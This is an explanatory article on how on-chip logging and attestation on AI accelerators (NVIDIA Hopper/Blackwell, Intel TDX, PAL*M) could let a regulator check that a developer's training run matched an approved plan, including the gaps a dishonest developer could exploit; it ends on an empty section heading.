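# On-chip logging and workload attestation on AI accelerators

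## What a reviewer wants the chips to prove

On-chip logging and workload attestation provide evidence about an AI training run from the hardware that performed it. In logging, the chip, or software running close to it, records events as they happen. In attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs it with a secret key, so that someone at a distance can check what was loaded. The chips are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training. Both techniques come from computer security. Cloud computing created a market for attestation because companies want to know what runs on the machines they rent. Policy researchers have since taken it up as a way to check that an AI developer did what it told a regulator it would do.

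A developer writes a plan for training a model, listing the chips, code and data it will use, the number of updates to the model, and the total computation. A regulator or auditor approves the plan before training begins. Three months later, when training is over, the reviewer wants to know whether the run matched the plan. It has only the developer's own account, perhaps a summary and some log files. The developer wrote these on machines it controlled, so a dishonest developer could hand over the same files as an honest one.

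O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that outsiders should be able to check claims about how a company used large-scale computing, down to a specific training run. They give two reasons that bear on an approved plan. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly, possibly before anyone has assessed the risks properly. A company that suspects its rivals of breaking a rule also has a reason to break it, and good evidence that the rivals are complying would weaken that reason. In such a check, the developer, which ran the training, has to prove something about it, and the verifier checks the proof.

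### An invented run

An invented example gives the task some numbers. A developer trains one model for 90 days on 16,384 GPUs, which sit in 2,048 servers of eight GPUs each. Every 10 seconds the cluster completes one training step, a single update of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from one batch of data. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes 777,600 steps. Suppose that each GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that it averages 40% of that peak. The speed is the round figure that Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, uses for her own estimates; she wrote the piece during a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The total comes to

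16,384 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ per step. For scale, US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented run reaches about half of that. Twice as many steps of the same size would have crossed the line.

### Five questions

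Gloria Z divides checks on declared AI workloads into accuracy (the declaration matches what happened), policy-adherence (what happened was allowed) and completeness (the declaration leaves nothing out). For a finished run with an approved plan, these checks reduce to five questions.

1. Which firmware ran? Firmware is the maker's low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Evidence about everything else on the chip tends to pass through it, so a developer who could swap the firmware could spoil the other answers too.
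2. Which program and data ran? A developer could use the right chips for the right number of days and train on data that the reviewer had ruled out.
3. How many training steps did the run take? The answer in the example should be 777,600. Since each step costs about the same, the count is also a simple route to the total compute.
4. Which chips took part, and when? This list is the cluster membership. The verifier needs identities as well as a number, because 16,384 genuine GPUs somewhere in the world are not necessarily the 16,384 in the plan.
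5. Did anything else run? If the record leaves out nothing that ran on the chips, it has completeness.

Completeness differs from the other points because it concerns anything that no record mentions, whereas for the others the developer can produce a record and defend it. Gloria Z gives a simple case in which the verifier inspects one virtual machine (a software-made computer that shares a physical one) and finds everything in order, but the operator has started another on the same hardware. Because the hardware isolates the two from each other, nothing in the inspected machine reveals the other.

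### Hashes, signatures and certificates

To check that the approved program ran, the verifier needs a way to recognise it, preferably without asking for the code again. A hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any length into a short string that is always the same for the same file. The usual reference is the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST calls its functions secure because it is infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or two messages with the same hash, and because any change to a message will very probably change the hash.

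A reviewer can write a 32-byte hash into the approved plan and, months later, compare it with the hash of whatever the chip loaded. A match shows that the chip loaded the approved file, but a verifier who has seen only a dataset's hash can't tell whether the dataset holds poetry or medical records. When the hardware, or software that the hardware has already checked, hashes firmware, software or data, engineers call the result a measurement. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a NIST guide to protecting servers, uses the word in this sense and suggests measurements as proof in compliance audits. A component's reference value is the published measurement that it should produce if it is genuine and approved.

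A hash doesn't show who computed it, so anyone can compute one and email it to the verifier. A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and can give everyone the matching public key. It combines the private key with the hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature and hash belong together. Signers sign the hash instead of the file mostly for efficiency, since the hash is usually much smaller, as NIST explained in an older version of the standard. If someone alters the file afterwards, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

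The verifier then needs a reason to trust the key. Anyone can make a key pair, and Gloria Z points out that without further evidence the verifier knows only that some key signed the hash. That evidence is a certificate, a short document that names a public key and its holder and is signed by someone else, in this case the chip's maker. Either the factory copies a private key into the chip or the chip generates its own, and the maker then signs a certificate for the matching public key. The maker's signing key may have its own certificate, signed by a more closely guarded key, and so on up to the maker's root key. The verifier checks each certificate in this chain up to the root key, which it accepts because it got that key from the maker by a route it trusts. All of this assumes that the private keys stay private. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS)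 Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, that attackers can forge evidence if the factory process leaks the keys.

### From power-on to a signed report

If the firmware measures the training program, something else must already have measured the firmware, or doctored firmware could report any hash its author chose. This chain of checks begins with the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key and on which every later check depends. Nothing beneath the root of trust can check it, so the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. Bartock and colleagues therefore want it as small as possible. They also note that building it into unchangeable hardware makes it harder to subvert but may leave the maker unable to patch a flaw.

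From there the machine starts up in stages. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and an operating-system kernel. The read-only code hashes the bootloader, puts the result where the bootloader can't alter it, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do it for an application. This is measured boot. A common way to store the results is a protected register that software can add to but not overwrite:

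new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value depends on every stage and on their order. A developer who loaded a different bootloader could not remove the trace without restarting the machine. Secure boot, a separate safeguard, blocks firmware that the maker has not signed. Measured boot only records what started, and the verifier decides whether that was acceptable.

Attestation would be of little use if the operator could alter a program's memory while it ran. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, even with full administrator rights. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, defines confidential computing as computation in a hardware-based TEE that can attest to its own state. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French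 cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor decrypts data as it arrives from main memory, works on it in isolation, and encrypts it again as it leaves. Some TEEs protect part of a single program, while others protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Some GPUs now have a confidential computing mode, which extends the protection to the GPU and lets it produce its own attestations.

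A TEE usually protects a customer's program from a hosting company that the customer distrusts. In the review of a training run, the developer wrote the program and may also own the machines, so the TEE has to protect the program from the developer.

An attestation report is a set of measurements signed with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. ANSSI lists its typical contents as a hash of the code, the processor model, the firmware version, a unique identifier for the chip, and the signature. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, then compares the measurements with reference values. The maker can supply those values for firmware. A developer's own training program has no such publisher, so its hash has to come from the approved plan, and the reviewer must collect it when approving the plan. If the reviewer approves only a prose description, there will be no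 reference hash to compare with the measurement later.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for attesting how developers build and run language models, summarises the traditional exchange, in which the verifier sends a challenge, the root of trust returns an authenticated measurement, and the verifier checks it. The challenge is normally a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just generated, and the chip signs it together with the measurements. Without the nonce, a developer could run the approved software for an hour in January, save the report, and send copies of it until April while the machines did something else. The nonce prevents this because a saved report can't contain a number generated after the report was signed.

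According to Birkholz and colleagues, the nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier generated the number. But the measurements may be much older, because a device can take them at start-up, store them, and sign them weeks later. A signed timestamp could provide more information, but the only clock available to many TEEs is outside the protected area, so they can't rely on it.

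### What a valid report leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier knows which key signed the report, but whether the contents are true depends on how the signer got them. For example, if the developer's program writes "step 500,000 complete" and passes it to the chip for signing, the statement is still only the developer's claim, so the verifier learns almost nothing new from a genuine signature. A hash that the chip itself computed over code in its own memory is much better evidence, because the developer did not supply the value.

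Even the better kind of evidence only identifies code. Gloria Z points out that attestation can show that a particular piece of software is running, but someone still has to read that software to find out whether it follows the policy. An approved program with a bug in its step counter would pass attestation every time while miscounting. A valid report also doesn't show where the chip is or what its owner is using it for. ANSSI notes that proof of a genuine TEE, taken alone, shows only that a TEE somewhere generated the report. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice that someone makes about it. Attestation gives the verifier information about a system's trustworthiness, but the verifier still has to decide whether to trust it.

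The plan covers 90 days, but a report describes a state at one moment, often start-up. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers a check of the start-up state valid only until unknown software loads and runs, which it regards as inevitable. ANSSI adds that an operator can give a TEE more memory after launch, and that the report does not cover what goes into it. Requesting reports more often helps only a little. A verifier that requested one every day of the example run would collect 90, with 8,640 training steps between consecutive reports.

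To cover those gaps, the verifier needs a record that grows with the run and that the developer can't revise without detection. The standard tool is an append-only log, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If the developer later edits the entry for step 300,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry for step 300,001. Repairing that entry changes its own hash, which creates a mismatch in the next one, and so on through all 477,600 later entries.

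A developer who holds the whole log can quickly recompute all the hashes, so something outside the developer's control needs to anchor the chain at intervals. The chip could sign the latest hash together with a nonce from the verifier, or the developer could send the verifier the latest hash every evening. With daily deposits, the developer could rewrite at most the current day's 8,640 steps unnoticed. The deposits don't reveal an entry that was already false when the program wrote it.

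## Firmware state: what shipping accelerators already sign

NVIDIA already sells data-centre GPUs that can sign a report on their own firmware. The Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) was the first to do so, and the newer Blackwell generation (the B100 and B200) can too. According to a post by NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their start-up firmware since the Volta V100, but Hopper was the first to have an on-chip root of trust and measured boot. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running confidential virtual machines, lists Hopper and Blackwell as the generations that support confidential computing mode today, with Rubin to follow.

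Most of the attestation system is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how it works by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepting its exchanges with an H100, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) give NVIDIA's own account in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

### From the fused key to the signed report

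During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on each GPU, where nobody can change it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from the fused secret and measurements of some of its early boot firmware. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the attestation reports. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

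Secure boot runs on several small processors that manage the GPU and do no training arithmetic. According to Gu and colleagues, it starts with a separate security chip on the board (if there is one), followed by the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, and the Secure Processor. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the next. Some of that firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the card. The rest comes from the server each time the GPU driver starts the card. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

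This shows only that NVIDIA signed the firmware. Signed firmware can still have security holes, and NVIDIA may since have revoked it, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the same research. A verifier therefore needs to know which firmware is on the chip, so the GPU has to measure it. The H100 has room for 64 measurement records. Hashing every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so the GPU hashes its firmware and a selection of security-relevant settings.

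The GPU also needs a protected connection to the rest of the server. The driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, which must be an Intel chip with TDX or an AMD chip with SEV. It opens a session with the GPU using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices, and they establish a shared secret from which they derive encryption keys. Computation inside the GPU runs at close to its usual speed, but encrypted transfers to and from the main processor are slower.

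Gu and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The driver and the GPU System Processor encrypt the contents of the commands they exchange, but leave most of the bookkeeping data around them readable in shared memory. Someone who controls the server could alter this data so that commands run twice, run in a different order, or don't run at all. When a training run is being checked, the developer may control the server.

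Once the session is open, the verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns its signed report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a doctored driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Then it reads the VBIOS and driver versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares the hashes in the report with the reference values. If everything matches, the operator can switch the GPU to its ready state. The GPU will not run programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, until it is in that state.

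NVIDIA's patents assign the job of generating reports to the Secure Processor, but a talk by its engineers assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues could not tell which was right, and they argue that it makes no difference to security because users have to trust both. That seems fair for a cloud customer, but a regulator who wanted the signing code audited would first have to find out where it runs.

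### What the claims establish

NVIDIA's verification service turns the raw report into a list of claims, most of them true-or-false results. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has 31 claims for each GPU and six for the request as a whole. These matter most to a reviewer:

| Claim | NVIDIA's field | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature valid | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | The certified attestation key signed this report |
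| Certificates valid | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | The chip's certificates have neither expired nor lost NVIDIA's approval |
| Nonce match | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | The GPU generated the report for this request |
| Chip identity | `ueid`, `hwmodel` | Which individual GPU signed, and its model |
| Firmware versions | `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version`, `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | Which NVIDIA releases the reference values come from |
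| Measurement match | `measres` | The GPU's hashes equal the ones NVIDIA published for those releases |
| Secure boot | `secboot` | Whether secure boot was on |
| Debugging | `dbgstat` | Whether the GPU's debugging facilities were on |
| Overall result | `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |

Most of the other claims cover whether the verifier could download the reference files, whether NVIDIA's signature on them is valid, and whether their versions match the GPU's. An optional claim lists a GPU's connections to the switches that link it to neighbouring GPUs, which is relevant to cluster membership.

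A reviewer could misread several of these, including the nonce match, which only confirms that the nonce in the report is the one sent to the GPU. If the developer requested the report and forwarded the result, the developer may also have chosen the nonce, so the reviewer has to check that the nonce in the result (`eat_nonce`) is the one the reviewer issued.

A measurement match also doesn't show that the GPU is running the approved version. The verifier looks up reference values for whatever version is listed in the report, so any genuine release can pass unless NVIDIA has revoked it. Suppose the approved plan specifies driver 590.48.01 and the developer installs an older release with a known security hole. The GPU reports the older version, the verifier fetches the reference file for that version, the hashes match, and the check passes. A reviewer should write the version numbers into the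 plan and compare them with the reported versions itself.

The driver version is the most misleading value, because a match doesn't show that the driver is genuine. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported changing the driver's code, loading the altered version and still passing attestation. A reply explained that the GPU measures the VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The driver runs on the main processor, so evidence about it has to come from the confidential virtual machine. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks both the GPU and the virtual machine, warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete confidential computing solution.

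NVIDIA's list has no field for a job's name, program, training data, start or finish time, number of steps or amount of computation. It also has no field showing whether confidential computing mode was on. The hashes that NVIDIA calls "runtime measurements" are the values in the GPU's report, as opposed to the reference values in NVIDIA's files, and they don't record what the GPU ran.

### Approved firmware, unapproved training

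In the hypothetical run of 16,384 GPUs, every GPU returns a valid report on the first morning showing the approved VBIOS and driver versions, and the developer then trains on data that the reviewer had ruled out. Apart from their nonces and signatures, the reports would be the same if the developer had trained on the approved data. The first morning's reports cannot reflect the training data, because each GPU accepts CUDA programs only after attestation.

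Repeating the request during the run wouldn't reveal which program was running, because the GPU would hash the same firmware and settings whatever the program. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so checking the whole cluster daily would take 2,048 requests a day, or 184,320 over the 90 days, and all of them could pass even if the wrong model were being trained.

Confidential mode even removes some clues that might have exposed the substitution. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU switches off its performance counters, which developers use to study how a program runs, because an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. It also limits the server's management controller to reading general information about the card's health. NVIDIA designed these restrictions to protect a tenant from the server's owner, but they would hide a forbidden training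 job from an outside monitor just as well.

### Firmware that changes after the report

A reviewer with a GPU's signed report may want to know whether the same firmware was still running days later. The lock on loaded firmware helps a good deal, because the developer can't replace the firmware without resetting the GPU. A reset also destroys the session keys, so the developer would have to stop the job, save the model's weights, restart the GPU, and set up the connection again.

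That is inconvenient but probably not much of a deterrent, because a developer running a 90-day job saves the weights regularly anyway in case a machine fails. If the reviewer requests reports only on day 1 and day 90, the developer could reset the GPUs into another firmware release on day 2 and reset them back on day 89. Both reports would show the approved versions, but neither would show which firmware ran during the 88 days in between.

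Secure boot, however, limits the developer to substitute firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Without a stolen signing key or a way around secure boot, the developer's best option is an older release with a useful flaw, and frequent requests at unpredictable times would make even that harder. Software inside the confidential virtual machine could also record every loss of the session, but the reviewer would then have to establish that the developer hadn't tampered with that software.

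### A chip that never enters confidential mode

The operator chooses whether to turn on confidential computing mode. Gu and colleagues describe the setting as a value stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and applied at the next reset. A developer that owns its servers can leave it off. NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation requires a supported GPU connected to a confidential virtual machine, so a reviewer can't get a report this way from a Hopper GPU in ordinary mode.

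NVIDIA also offers data-centre operators a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, its agent collects signed measurements from the GPU while it is running and sends them to the same attestation service. This works outside confidential mode on Blackwell and newer GPUs, while on Hopper the agent runs without attestation. A developer could therefore prove which firmware its Blackwell GPUs run without the cost and complexity of confidential virtual machines. But NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as opt-in and installed by the customer, so a regulator would have to require it, and a GPU without the agent would send nothing.

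The evidence is also weaker because in ordinary mode the server's administrator can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. A firmware report can therefore be accurate while the administrator alters the training program's data in memory. Gu and colleagues tested how much register access confidential mode blocks by reading every position in an H100's control-register space, about 4.2 million reads in each mode. In ordinary mode 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. They could not find out what all of those positions are for.

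NVIDIA's claims don't include the mode, so a reviewer has to infer it. On Hopper, the measured settings include some that confidential mode configures, so a match is indirect evidence that the mode was on. A Blackwell GPU can pass attestation in either mode, so an explicit field would be safer there. NVIDIA is also extending attestation beyond confidential computing in other ways. In a conference talk abstract, Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention out-of-band attestation, which uses a separate management path, and attestation of whole racks of Rubin hardware.

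### Who holds the reference values

NVIDIA publishes a signed file of expected measurements, called a reference integrity manifest, for each VBIOS and driver release. It also runs a service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Its Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's attestation report with the manifests and returns a signed pass or fail. The Remote Attestation Service opened for the H100 in July 2023 and added Blackwell in January 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025).

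With a local verifier, a reviewer can run the comparison on its own computer and see every hash, but the reviewer still depends on NVIDIA for the reference values. For example, Intel's Trust Authority normally forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. Its optional local verifier removes that step but still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

A match then shows that the GPU runs what NVIDIA released, but the reviewer has only NVIDIA's word for what that firmware does. Census Labs, a security firm that tested H100 machines in Google's cloud, found that attestation worked as expected but that outsiders could not verify some of the firmware it relied on. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. The group, an industry standards body, suggests a single vetted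 audit that all customers can rely on, or publishing the software with a public log that prevents anyone from quietly changing the record later. Either would suit a regulator, since one audit of a firmware release would serve every training run that used it.

NVIDIA also decides what counts as a pass. Until December 2024 its service passed GPUs running pre-release drivers, even though NVIDIA had marked the certificates for those drivers as on hold. Since then, GPUs running these drivers pass only if the client asks the service to allow them. The change was sensible, but the same GPU in the same state could pass in November and fail in December. A reviewer that stores only the overall result could not tell later which rule had applied, so it should also keep the raw report, the certificates and the reference files.

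In a sample result that Intel publishes for a Blackwell GPU, the certificates for the VBIOS and driver reference files expire in October and December 2027, while the GPU's own certificates run until the year 9999. An auditor who reopened the case in 2028 would need evidence that the reference certificates were valid at the time of the run.

Relying on a commercial service also creates practical dependence. Under NVIDIA's (2026) confidential computing terms, commercial use needs a paid licence, and NVIDIA collects device attestation data and may collect details that uniquely identify a customer's GPU. It would therefore learn something about which chips a regulator was checking, and when. NVIDIA does offer software that keeps local copies of reference values and certificate status, which should reduce the number of queries. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error and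 no result, unless the customer uses the local verifier. The Trusted Computing Group worries that one false alarm could condemn hardware worth millions. In the invented run, a fault affecting one report in a thousand would produce about 16 failures each time the reviewer checked the cluster. A missing or failed report is a reason to ask questions, but it would be rash to treat it as proof of cheating.

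The maker's double role matters less when the maker has no part in the training run. NVIDIA still has an interest in the outcome, because the developer may be a large customer. But to help one developer cheat on firmware, NVIDIA would have to certify false values in a system that its other customers also rely on. That seems a reasonable basis for trust on the narrow question of which firmware was on the chip, though it would be a poor one if the maker had trained the model.

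### Other makers' accelerators

None of this necessarily applies to AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, Microsoft Maia, Intel Gaudi or Huawei Ascend chips. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as the first commercial one for GPUs. They also mention academic work on confidential computing for other accelerators, where researchers generally have more freedom to customise the hardware. Those research designs don't show what chips on sale can sign.

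Mentions of AMD and Intel can be misleading here because both companies appear in NVIDIA's scheme as makers of the main processor. An attestation report from an AMD server processor covers the virtual machine running on it, not an AMD accelerator in the same server. Intel's Trust Authority is a verifier, and the GPUs on its list of supported hardware are NVIDIA's H100 and B200, so the list doesn't show what Intel's own accelerators can attest.

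The reviewer of such a plan would have to ask each maker the same questions. Does every chip have its own secret key, with a certificate that outsiders can check? Will the chip sign a nonce chosen by the reviewer? Does the report identify the firmware version, and does the maker publish reference values for it? Does the chip produce the report in ordinary operation, or only in a special mode? A shared standard would make the answers easier to compare, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that new accelerators are beginning to support SPDM, the protocol NVIDIA uses. SPDM standardises how messages are exchanged with the chip, but each maker would still supply its own reference values.

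Attestation is harder to trust when a cloud company designs its own chips. The Trusted Computing Group argues that customers gain some assurance when the hardware vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two are less likely to collude, and it observes that cloud providers increasingly make their own silicon. Google designs its TPUs, runs the data centres that house them, and trains its own models on them. If a regulator relied on Google's reference values and signing keys to check a Google training run, Google would be vouching for itself. To avoid that, the regulator would need an outside auditor to examine the firmware and file its hashes before the run began, and some independent check on how Google issues keys to its chips.

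## Workload identity: which program, data and model ran

A GPU's firmware report doesn't identify the training job. On a server with confidential computing, the confidential virtual machine on the main processor can identify it, because the training program starts and reads its data there, and sends work to the GPU from there.

### From a report on a machine to a report on a job

An Intel server collects the evidence in stages. When the operator launches the virtual machine, Intel's TDX module (the trusted software that manages these machines) hashes the machine's starting image. If that image includes a small measuring program, the launch hash covers the program too. The training code can also be part of the image, or the measuring program can hash the code before running it. During the job, the measuring program hashes the training configuration and the dataset, and at the end it hashes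 the finished model.

Software inside the virtual machine can fill a field in the processor's report. The measuring program puts its hashes there, and the signature covers them together with the launch hash. The computer scientist N. Asokan calls the result a "Certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash" (Asokan, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*).

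The signature doesn't guarantee that these hashes are correct, but the launch hash identifies the program that supplied them, and a reviewer can read that program before the run. If the program hashes everything it loads, its hashes are nearly as reliable as ones the processor computed itself.

This statement must also cover the GPU. If the developer sends the virtual machine's report and a GPU's report separately, both could be genuine even though the GPU is idle in another building and the training runs on a card in ordinary mode. To rule this out, the virtual machine has to request the GPU's report itself, check it, and include it in its own signed statement. Gloria Z notes that a client can already get both reports together. The encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU then ties the later work to the GPU that signed the report.

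### Laminator and PAL\*M

PAL\*M, an academic system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, is the most developed version of this idea. It produces signed statements, called property attestations, that describe how a model or dataset was made without revealing the model or data.

Its predecessor, Laminator, ran machine learning inside Intel SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program. It could sign four kinds of statement: that a dataset has a certain distribution of attributes, that a model came from certain training inputs, that a model got a certain test score, and that a model gave a certain answer to a query. Asokan reports tests on small classifiers of census data, faces and film reviews. Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and about 2% to the time for the dataset statistics. But all the computation ran on the main processor, which is far too slow for a language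 model.

PAL\*M runs workloads in a TDX virtual machine and on an NVIDIA H100. It involves four parties: a prover that runs the operation, an initiator that requests it and passes on the evidence, a verifier that checks the evidence, and a trusted authority that supplies reference values. In an approved training run, the developer would be the prover and probably the initiator too, and the reviewer would be the verifier.

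1. The initiator sends the name of the operation, a challenge, and the inputs or their location.
2. The virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory and hashes them there.
3. It runs the operation, using the GPU for the heavy arithmetic, and hashes the outputs.
4. It collects the GPU's attestation and puts the measurements, the operation's name and the challenge into the report field.
5. The processor adds a tag that only a secret key in the hardware can produce. The tag is necessary because the report next passes through software that the operator controls.
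6. Intel's quoting enclave, a separate protected program, checks the tag and signs the report.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the virtual machine, the GPU and the hashes with their reference values.

The verifier doesn't have to be online during the job, so the researchers suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp. A reviewer who approves a plan in advance could do better by issuing a random number on the day of approval, which would show that the virtual machine accepted the request after the number was issued.

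The operations cover most of a language model's life:

| Operation | What the virtual machine hashes |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The raw dataset and the processed one |
| Attribute distribution | The dataset and the statistics computed from it |
| Measurement binding | Two different kinds of hash of the same dataset |
| Training | The model's architecture, the configuration, the tokeniser (which splits text into the units a model reads), the dataset and the trained model |
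| Optimisation, such as fine-tuning | The original and changed models, the tokeniser, the configuration, the type of change and any extra data |
| Evaluation | The model, the tokeniser, the test set and the score |
| Inference | The query, the model, the tokeniser, the response and, for a chat, its history |

The verifier can chain these statements when the output hash of one equals the input hash of the next. Developers rarely train on raw data, so a reviewer who has inspected the raw text needs the preprocessing statement to connect it to the data used for training. Otherwise the developer could add forbidden material during preprocessing.

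The main alternative to trusting the hardware is a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, such a proof takes about 15 minutes for one training iteration of VGG11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the 777,600 steps of the hypothetical run one after another would take about 22 years. Each step would probably take longer to prove, because the run's model would be vastly larger than VGG11.

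### Hashing data in any order

If a dataset fits in protected memory, the virtual machine can load it, hash it once, and use it. But training sets can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so software usually leaves them on disk and reads records as it needs them. The operator controls the disk and could swap the data after the virtual machine has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when it is used.

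This creates another problem, because training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash changes with the order. PAL\*M uses an incremental multiset hash. It turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplies the numbers:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod q

Here *h* is a hash function and *q* is a fixed prime 2,048 bits long. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the final hash doesn't depend on the order in which records are processed. If the operator repeats, drops or alters a record, the product changes. Because each record is hashed with its position number, swapping records changes the product too. If the program asks for record 5 and the operator supplies record 9, the virtual machine hashes the contents of record 9 with the number 5, which gives the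 wrong product.

The product is the same for every order of the records, so it doesn't reveal which order the program used. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that order can affect properties such as a model's fairness. A reviewer concerned about this could require the hashed configuration to include the random seed. The method also works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that use only part of a dataset, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, which lets a verifier check individual records against one overall hash.

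### How far the tests are from frontier training

The prototype ran on one server with one H100. The researchers trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. They evaluated these three models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and German–English translation, and ran inference on questions about stories. Some of the timings were:

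| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 training, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| GPT-2 training, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
| Llama fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| Llama on MMLU, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.24% |
| Llama chat session, 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% |
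| Statistics on BookCorpus, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% |

The paper's abstract gives an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but two of these rows slightly exceed that. The percentages in the table are shares of the running time with PAL\*M. Measured against the time without it, GPT-2 training took 5.9% longer, the chat session 12.8% and the dataset statistics 74%, though a developer needs to compute the statistics only once per dataset. The comparison runs were already inside a confidential virtual machine, so none of these figures include the overhead of confidential computing.

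For large models, the hashing would probably add little computing time. It takes roughly 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the operation, while the computation per record grows with the model, from 43 milliseconds for GPT-2 to 311 for fine-tuning Llama. If each GPU in the hypothetical run reads one record of 1,024 tokens at every step, the length the researchers used for GPT-2, each server would hash 6.2 million records in 90 days. That would take one processor core about 4.2 hours.

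The main gap is in the scale and structure of the job. The GPT-2 run took less than seven hours on one GPU, while the invented run uses 35 million GPU-hours, about five million times as many. The invented run also uses 2,048 virtual machines, while PAL\*M's tests used only one. Each server could sign for its own share of the data, and the verifier could multiply the partial hashes together to get the hash of the whole dataset. But the servers constantly exchange updates to the weights, so the model on each server depends on data that the others read. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, including what happens when some of the servers are dishonest.

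### What the formal proof assumes

The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks by an adversary who can read, alter and replay every message on the network. They modelled four versions, with data in memory or on disk and public or private outputs. Tamarin confirmed for each that a verifier accepts a statement only if the genuine quoting enclave signed it, the named virtual machine was running, and the inputs had been in protected memory.

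These results assume that Intel's processor, TDX module and quoting enclave and NVIDIA's H100 work as described and keep their keys secret. They don't cover side channels (leaks through timing or power use, for example) or physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus or swapping GPUs. The model also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't test whether an operator could reassign the GPU partway through a job. The tool assumes that different data produce different multiset hashes, which the researchers argue separately by hand.

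The proof covers the protocol and represents training as an abstract function. A bug in the Python hashing code would therefore make the evidence wrong without invalidating the proof.

### Graphcore's attempt to put the job report on the accelerator

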